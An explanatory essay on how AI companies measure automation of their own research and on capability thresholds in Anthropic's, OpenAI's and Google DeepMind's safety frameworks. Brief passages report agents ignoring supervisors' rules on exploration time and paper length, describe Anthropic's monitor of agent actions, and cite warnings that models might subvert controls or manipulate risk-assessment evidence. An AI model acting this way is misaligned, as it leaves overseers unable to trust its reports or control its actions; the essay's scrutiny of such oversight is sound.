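Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho took the idea from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. O\*NET is too coarse for this purpose. Its first listed task for computer scientists, to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

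The tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The "run" category includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large computing clusters healthy and the service to customers stable. Denain and colleagues split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They went into more detail where the work requires "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe.

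| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Is occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming or polishing write-ups | The same work in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close human direction | Make the decisions and stitch the pieces together |
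| 4, leads | Completes most of the task end to end from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve outputs |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

Denain and colleagues assigned the first ratings themselves and call them "quite subjective". They suggest that internal benchmarks could eventually replace personal judgment. They also warn that a list of human tasks may mislead, because AI systems might not need to write memos to one another and might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

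The upper ratings measure permission as well as capability. If a company requires a person to approve every training run before it starts, the task of launching runs can't be rated above level 4, however good the model is.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic applied Epoch AI's ratings to its own work and called the result the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method, which has four steps:

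1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It grouped them into 542 nodes at different levels of detail, of which 378 are the most specific kinds of task.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation level, from AL0 to AL5.

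In August, Claude led 26% of the work, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at the top level would have to identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. This definition is a little stricter than Epoch AI's, which allows some human involvement.

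Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. This includes the 26% that Claude leads, so at least 64% of the work is at level 3, where people still direct Claude closely.

The comparison with February also depends on the list of tasks. If Anthropic applied its July list to both dates, the index leaves out anything that staff did in February but had stopped doing by July. The sample may also miss some human work in both months, because agents log everything they do, while two researchers who settle a project's direction over lunch may leave no record.

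Claude both investigated the tasks and rated its own contribution to them. Using a separate model for the rating keeps the investigator from grading its own account, but two Claude models may well make the same mistakes. An AI judge accepted more than twice as much freelance work as human evaluators did, but it was assessing quality rather than who had done the work, so this result doesn't show which way Claude's ratings might be wrong.

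The 26% share of work at level 4 depends on where a rater draws the line between levels 3 and 4. Suppose a researcher asks for an experiment in one paragraph, Claude writes the code, and she corrects it twice. One rater might call that close direction, and another supervision with course corrections. A stricter rater who moved a third of the level 4 work down to level 3 would reduce the share to about 17%. A more lenient one who moved a fifth of the level 3 work up would raise it to about 39%. Anthropic could narrow this range by having staff rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publishing how often their ratings matched Claude's.

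### Counting tasks or counting hours

A percentage of "work" also depends on how much weight each task gets. In an example with invented numbers, a research group has 100 tasks to do.

| Kind of task | Number | Hours each, without AI | Total hours | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 1 | 60 | 4 |
| Design | 30 | 4 | 120 | 3 |
| Planning | 10 | 12 | 120 | 2 |

AI leads 60% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only 20% of the hours (60 of 300). It is at level 3 or above on 90% of the tasks, which account for 60% of the hours. The group could truthfully publish either the task percentages or the hour percentages.

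Weighting by hours also requires choosing which hours to count, because automation changes how long people spend on a task. Suppose each coding task now takes a person only 12 minutes of supervision, and nothing else has changed. People then spend 12 of their 252 hours on coding, so AI-led tasks take up under 5% of their current hours. An index weighted by current hours would therefore fall as AI took over more completely. The hours people would have needed without AI are a better weight, but somebody has to estimate them, and that gets harder as fewer people do the work by hand.

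Neither method of counting accounts for how important each task is. A planning decision may determine whether the other 90 tasks were worth doing, and in this example AI contributes least to planning.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has set two milestones instead of rating every task. The first is an "automated research intern", defined as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached this goal, based on its own measurements. The second is an automated AI researcher, which it aims to build by March 2028.

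The intern's definition is more specific than anything in OpenAI's five levels, but it doesn't include a success rate or limit how much direction the intern may need. "Under human direction" could correspond to Epoch AI's level 3 or level 4. The evidence on long tasks is also weaker than the definition requires. In the six months before the announcement, agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and those tasks take a person at most a working day, rather than the few days in the definition.

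Much of the other evidence concerns how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of agent running time each) for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures input, so an agent stuck on one bug for eight hours still counts as a full workday. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too.

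Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. This suggests that agents now do some of the troubleshooting that used to take up people's time, though OpenAI offers it only as an anecdote.

OpenAI used Epoch AI's six categories to sort the text its agents produce, but did not assign Epoch AI's ratings. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, every category had grown, including technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the text. Measuring by text volume probably exaggerates the gap between planning and coding, because a program can run to thousands of lines while a recommendation to cancel a project could take one sentence.

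### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

In its second report, of 18 November, OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The rates vary widely by kind of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

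| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication tasks | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users (inference) | 25% |

Some of these rows are broad categories, and others are single kinds of task within them. Still, they show that "coding" is too broad for one automation level, since success is much rarer on inference code than on research infrastructure in general.

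OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. For example, if agents did only monitoring (79% success) and inference code (25%), increasing monitoring from 10% of the tasks to 40% would raise the overall success rate from about 30% to 47% without any improvement in the model. Changes in delegation could also lower the success rate, because researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder tasks.

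OpenAI's method of counting successes adds another uncertainty. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It is easy to tell whether a repaired program runs, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. The exclusion therefore probably skews the figures towards the kinds of work that agents do best.

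If agents complete 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% time horizon on the company's own work is probably about two hours, whereas METR's 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week. Naam concludes that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and says Google's data show the same gap. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because METR times people who are new to each task, and OpenAI's tasks are whatever its researchers happened to delegate. But a difference of more than tenfold is hard to explain by the timing alone, and the messiness of real work probably explains much of it.

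OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all of these ideas, though models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. This is weak evidence, because people's memories of who thought of what are unreliable, but it covers the deciding and designing that success rates mostly don't measure.

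In the most direct outside test of that work, agents received a research question and ran the whole project, which is roughly what Epoch AI's level 4 requires. The original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports that the agents ignored rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. An agent can thus complete a whole project without producing anything its supervisor would approve.

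### Levels defined by a labour multiplier

A scale can also define levels by how much AI multiplies research labour, an approach associated with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. If a team of 50 with AI achieves as much as 100 similar people would without it, the multiplier is 2. The levels could be multipliers of, say, 2, 5 and 10. Unlike Epoch AI's ratings, these numbers have meaningful distances between them, since a multiplier of 4 is twice a multiplier of 2. They also don't require a list of tasks, so they would still work if AI changed what researchers do.

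Nobody can observe the same team without AI, so one way to estimate AI's effect is to ask the researchers. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply the team's value by about 1.7 (1/0.6). In a separate OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

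Staff at Anthropic gave a much higher figure. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Differences between the two companies' models may explain some of the gap, but the wording of the questions probably explains more. People asked about giving up colleagues have to consider what those colleagues contribute, while people asked about their own productivity are likely to think of the tasks that AI speeds up most.

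Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the Slack answers very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into them, and one person's gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

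METR's doubts partly reflect its own experience. In a 2025 trial, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarizes, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, a multiplier of 1.25, but it had increased their time by 19%, a multiplier of about 0.84. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is little guide to the effect of current models. But the trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. A similar trial inside an AI company would be much better evidence than a poll.

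### Share of work and speed of progress

AI can take over most of the tasks in a process without speeding it up much, because the remaining tasks still take time. This is known as Amdahl's law. In the example with 100 tasks, suppose that AI does all the coding and this takes no human time. The total falls from 300 hours to 240, so the work goes 1.25 times as fast, although AI leads 60% of the tasks. If AI also halves the design time, the total falls to 180 hours and the speed-up is 1.67. Even if all 90 coding and design tasks took no human time, planning would still take 120 hours, so the work could go at most 2.5 times as fast.

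Anthropic has met this limit in practice. Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code, but as its output grew, human code review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share of code is also a poor guide because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value, a post from Redwood Research suggests. The post estimates that engineers might therefore be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

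Faster labour doesn't speed up research proportionally either, because experiments also need computing power. Economists often model this by making output grow with labour raised to a power between 0 and 1. If that exponent is one half and computing power stays fixed, four times the labour only doubles the pace of research, and a multiplier of 12 would make it about 3.5 times as fast.

The best estimate of the pace at Anthropic is lower than that. METR concluded from the company's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks,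 the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. This estimate doesn't establish whether the acceleration crosses the twofold threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

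The figures for Anthropic are therefore compatible. Claude can lead a quarter of the work and contribute heavily to over 90% of it, and staff can feel 12 times as productive, while the models improve about twice as fast as before. But the last figure is also open to doubt. METR points out that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement. It also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

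OpenAI's own version of the index shows a smaller difference. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, ixbt.com reports, which is only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, however, doubled between March and October. Epoch AI's trend covers the leading models from all companies and overlaps with the period that OpenAI measures, so it isn't a baseline from before the acceleration, and the smaller difference doesn't show that OpenAI gets less help from AI than Anthropic does.

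Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi, so METR's central estimate is well above his forecast. The newsletter also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's automation data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. That projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the first 26%. The low success rates on some of OpenAI's tasks and the absence of any work at level 5 are reasons to doubt it.

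### Metrics that don't depend on levels

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a wider set of metrics and recommends that companies and third parties track them. The metrics are meant to show how far automation has gone, whether it speeds up dangerous capabilities more than safety research, and whether human oversight is keeping pace. They include the capital share of AI R&D spending, how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' controls.

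The capital share is the part of the budget that goes to computing and equipment instead of people. It should rise if agents replace researchers, but it can also rise without any automation. A company that spends $100 million on research staff and $300 million on computing has a capital share of 75%. If it doubled its computing to train larger models, the share would rise to 86%. The metric is therefore most useful alongside figures on how the computing was used. OpenAI publishes one such figure. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. OpenAI calculated this at the prices it charges customers, so its actual cost may be lower.

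Data on how people spend their time would show whether they are moving from doing tasks to choosing and checking them. Epoch AI's ratings imply this shift but don't measure it. Such data is also harder to fake than an automation level, since engineers at a company that claims AI leads its coding should spend little time on code.

Anthropic has published figures relevant to oversight. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Researchers also supervise their own agents, but with so many agents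 at work, much of the supervision that level 4 assigns to people must in practice be brief or automated. The blocked actions were not necessarily attempts at subversion, because a careless command can be as dangerous as a deliberate one.

Anthropic found that safety work received about 6% of its AI R&D computing in one week of July, and about 12% of the computing for AI-driven work. The higher share in AI-driven work might mean that automation favours safety research, though one week is a small sample. Anthropic also cautions that safety research often takes a lot of time without needing much computing.

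### What outsiders can check

Nearly all the figures for automation come from companies that sell the models. A high automation level impresses investors but may also attract regulators, so these companies have reasons both to overstate it and to understate it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and found that the public version understated the acceleration at the time.

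METR's review is the most substantial outside check so far. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing and headcount, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

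McCandlish's concern is reasonable for details of training methods, but much less so for automation ratings. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its staff. These evaluators could draw their own sample of tasks and rate them without seeing Claude's answers. They could then publish the results by category, weighted both by number of tasks and by hours, without disclosing how any model was trained. If OpenAI let the same evaluators rate its tasks by the same rules, the two companies' levels would be comparable for the first time.

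## Capability levels that trigger safety measures

A developer that sets a capability threshold promises to respond if its model reaches it, for example by adding safeguards or letting outsiders review its work. The developer therefore has to argue that its model has or hasn't reached the threshold. By contrast, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index could rise from 26% to 60% without obliging the company to do anything. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary framework that sets capability thresholds, and all three include thresholds for AI that does AI research.

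Duties change a developer's incentives, because calling a system an "innovator" attracts attention but declaring that it has crossed a threshold brings new obligations. It also matters who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that a new model had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. This is a weaker finding than concluding that the model has them. In February, Anthropic (2026) had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI-research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

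### Replacing researchers or accelerating progress

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks "AI self-improvement" as a separate category because it could create new challenges for human control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for "automated R&D in key domains", including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests models only on AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The table summarizes what each framework's thresholds for AI research measure.

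| Framework | Replacing or assisting researchers | Accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a superhuman research-scientist agent | Critical: one model generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
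| Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the earlier rate of progress, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Able to do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at about the same cost | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

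AI can reach OpenAI's Critical level or Anthropic's threshold either by replacing research staff or by accelerating progress enough, and it could do one without the other. AI that runs every experiment while people choose the direction could greatly accelerate progress without replacing the staff. Conversely, IFP, an American policy think tank, notes that even full automation of AI research might only keep progress on its current trend, for example if suitable data become scarce.

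OpenAI's acceleration test is also much stricter than Anthropic's. If a model generation took 20 weeks in 2024, OpenAI's Critical level would require the same improvement in four weeks, a fivefold acceleration. Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold acceleration.

OpenAI's High level is much easier to reach. OpenAI ran a poll comparing its newest internal model with a mid-career engineer, which is almost the same comparison that defines this level. Only 28 people answered, but nearly all preferred the model, which suggests that OpenAI's models have reached the High level or are close to it.

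### Anthropic's twofold-acceleration test

Anthropic's test requires the company to observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Progress must also be double the fastest rate the company has observed over at least three model generations without such help. Finally, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

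"Double" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold increase overall. Two such years in one would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet this definition. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers noticed that the earlier wording could have meant either doubled progress or doubled productivity.

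Anthropic revised the test again in July to cover cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and would now gain only 5 without AI. If AI brings the gain back up to 10, it has doubled the pace of research, but the models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, which would require a gain of 20 points a year.

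The threshold requires much weaker evidence for the cause of the increase than for the speed itself. Anthropic needs only to find it plausible that automation is substantially responsible, so it can't avoid the threshold just because a larger staff or more computing power might also explain the increase.

### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic's first risk report under the rewritten policy concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its harness and tools.

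METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate. The lowest probability that employees could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was almost zero, so even sixteen such answers would not establish that the risk was very low.

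The survey's framing may also have encouraged reassuring answers. It opened with a statement that employees' responses were a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered both the framing and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, as it had found in its own trial with programmers. It doubted even more that they could judge the upper limits of a model they had hardly used.

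Five of the 16 employees initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been forecasting a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Nobody followed up with the other 11, so the procedure could only lower the apparent risk. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. METR also found that one of the five never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one.

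METR's most important objection was that even a perfect survey would only have shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. Progress could still accelerate massively if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people set the direction. The threshold in Anthropic's policy already covered both full automation and acceleration, so ruling out full automation addressed only half of it. METR also wanted evidence for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

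METR concluded from outside evidence that the risk was very low. METR's own tests had shown the model's limits, and in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field. This evidence is good, but much of it came after the model's release, too late to help decide whether releasing it was safe.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the report to disclose that one employee had not answered the question and to specify that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements to the harness. These revisions would correct the description of the survey but not improve the survey itself. For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested tracking measures such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which might give earlier warning. Anthropic redacted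 nothing from the review but had the right to veto its publication.

### From "may imminently meet" to "has met"

By September 2026, Anthropic had estimated the size of the acceleration. The system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. Because that is a lower bound, it doesn't by itself rule out a twofold acceleration. The system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

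In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the figure at 1.9, up from 1.7 in the Haiku card. Part of the increase came from adding recent internal models, not from a change in the pace of research.

An estimate of 1.9 can support either conclusion. It is below 2, but its confidence interval includes 2, and the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. The choice of baseline adds uncertainty. The policy requires a baseline without significant help from AI, but AI was already helping with some research during METR's baseline period, which ended in October 2025. A baseline without that help might be slower, which would make the acceleration larger. However, METR cautions that its baseline may have been unusually slow, and a more typical one would make the acceleration smaller.

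METR's staff leaned towards the view that the models had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works there but did not describe herself as part of the investigation, wrote that "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have occurred already, thezvi reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, is more cautious. It finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, but agrees that their catastrophic risk was low. Both findings can be true because the threshold is an early warning that a developer can cross well before its models become dangerous.

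Outsiders could not have reached this judgment from public models alone. IFP reports that, as of August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. METR had seen results from unreleased models, but it notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's data.

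ETV Bharat reported that on 5 November Sam McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its safety policy. Anthropic seems to have given an answer within days, in the filing for its stock-market launch. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, cites a research-administration organization called CASRAI as reporting that Anthropic changed the filing's wording. Anthropic had first written that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, and by 10 November the wording was "has met". The article also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy the day before the launch.

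If these second-hand reports are right, Anthropic reversed its September verdict within about two months. The underlying evidence had changed much less, from at least 1.5 to about 1.9. A stock-market filing also creates different incentives from a voluntary safety policy, because investors can sue a company that hides an important risk. But Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and opposes Anthropic's approach, claims that the company privately tells investors that self-improving AI is a competitive advantage.

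### What Anthropic has to do after crossing the threshold

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at the automated-R&D threshold, the company itself plans to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public targets, not "hard commitments".

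The plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI-development activities, and systematic checks of Claude's behaviour. Anthropic would use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious conduct by employees or AI systems. It had launched the security projects by April 2026, so some of this work didn't depend on a verdict.

If a risk report covers a model beyond the threshold and its redactions prevent readers from assessing its conclusions, at least one external reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must examine the full version and publish comments.

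Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similarly capable model. In that case, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay as long as necessary or until it loses its lead. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is serious, but every company in a close race can use it, so the promise to delay may never apply when the race is most intense.

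Anthropic can pause even when its policy doesn't require it to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the first training stage of its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher safety standard. The delay shows that Anthropic is willing to slow its own development, but it doesn't show that the threshold required it to.

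### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons treat help with inventing weapons separately from help with known ones. An AI system reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is currently the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. With its help, a well-funded team could do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists.

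CB-2 doesn't require the AI to act alone, since a human team can direct it and do the physical work. It therefore resembles the weaker version of OpenAI's level 4, AI that can "aid in invention". But CB-2 also defines a human baseline and a measure of significance, which is that the weapons must be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

At CB-1, Anthropic maintains protections called ASL-3, which include filters against dangerous requests and measures to prevent theft of the model. At CB-2, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats.

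The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, of June 2026, concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. That conclusion depends on the difference between helping experts and substituting for the rarest ones. Under Anthropic's wording of March 2025, the test was whether a model could substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the card, saying the new version better matched the threat. The revision may well be an improvement, but a negative verdict would have been harder to defend under the older wording.

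### Precise thresholds and broad ones

A precise threshold lets outsiders check whether AI has crossed it, but it can miss the danger it is meant to detect. The twofold acceleration test measures the pace of progress, while IFP describes a separate danger, that automation reduces human oversight. If AI took over most research while progress continued at its usual pace, people might understand much less of how developers train new models. The acceleration test would not detect this, and Anthropic's other test would not do so until AI could replace the entire research staff.

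Precise tests also go out of date. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance in October 2024, saying they could miss new risks or be stricter than the risk justified. It also downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently, because it no longer thought this ability alone required stronger safeguards.

Broad thresholds avoid these problems but let the developer decide what the words mean. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for a "superhuman research-scientist", although models already outperform people on some narrow research tasks. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version describes safeguards for High capabilities but not yet for Critical ones, the highest level. OpenAI could therefore declare that a model had reached the Critical level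 without outsiders knowing what safeguards it then had to apply.

Independent evaluators could reduce this discretion. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that had no external evaluator. Government institutes and private testers had examined the model's biological and cyber capabilities. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment and suggests that third parties should ultimately judge whether each developer's argument is adequate. Amodei has called for laws that would let regulators block the training or internal use of models with unacceptable risks.

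Independent review matters more as AI does more of the research. Anthropic warns in its policy that once models reach the automated-R&D threshold, they may produce much of the analysis behind the risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk, the risk that its models pursue harmful goals. Such a review may find errors that people missed, but it can't replace a review by someone who doesn't depend on the model being assessed.

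One way to combine the two kinds of threshold is to use a precise figure to start an outside review and a broad standard to decide what safeguards follow. Similarly, Anthropic suggests that earlier, more measurable thresholds could trigger less demanding duties. If an estimated speed-up of 1.5 times had automatically required an external review, the Claude Opus 5.5 card would have triggered one in September. METR was already investigating by then, but only because Anthropic had invited it.
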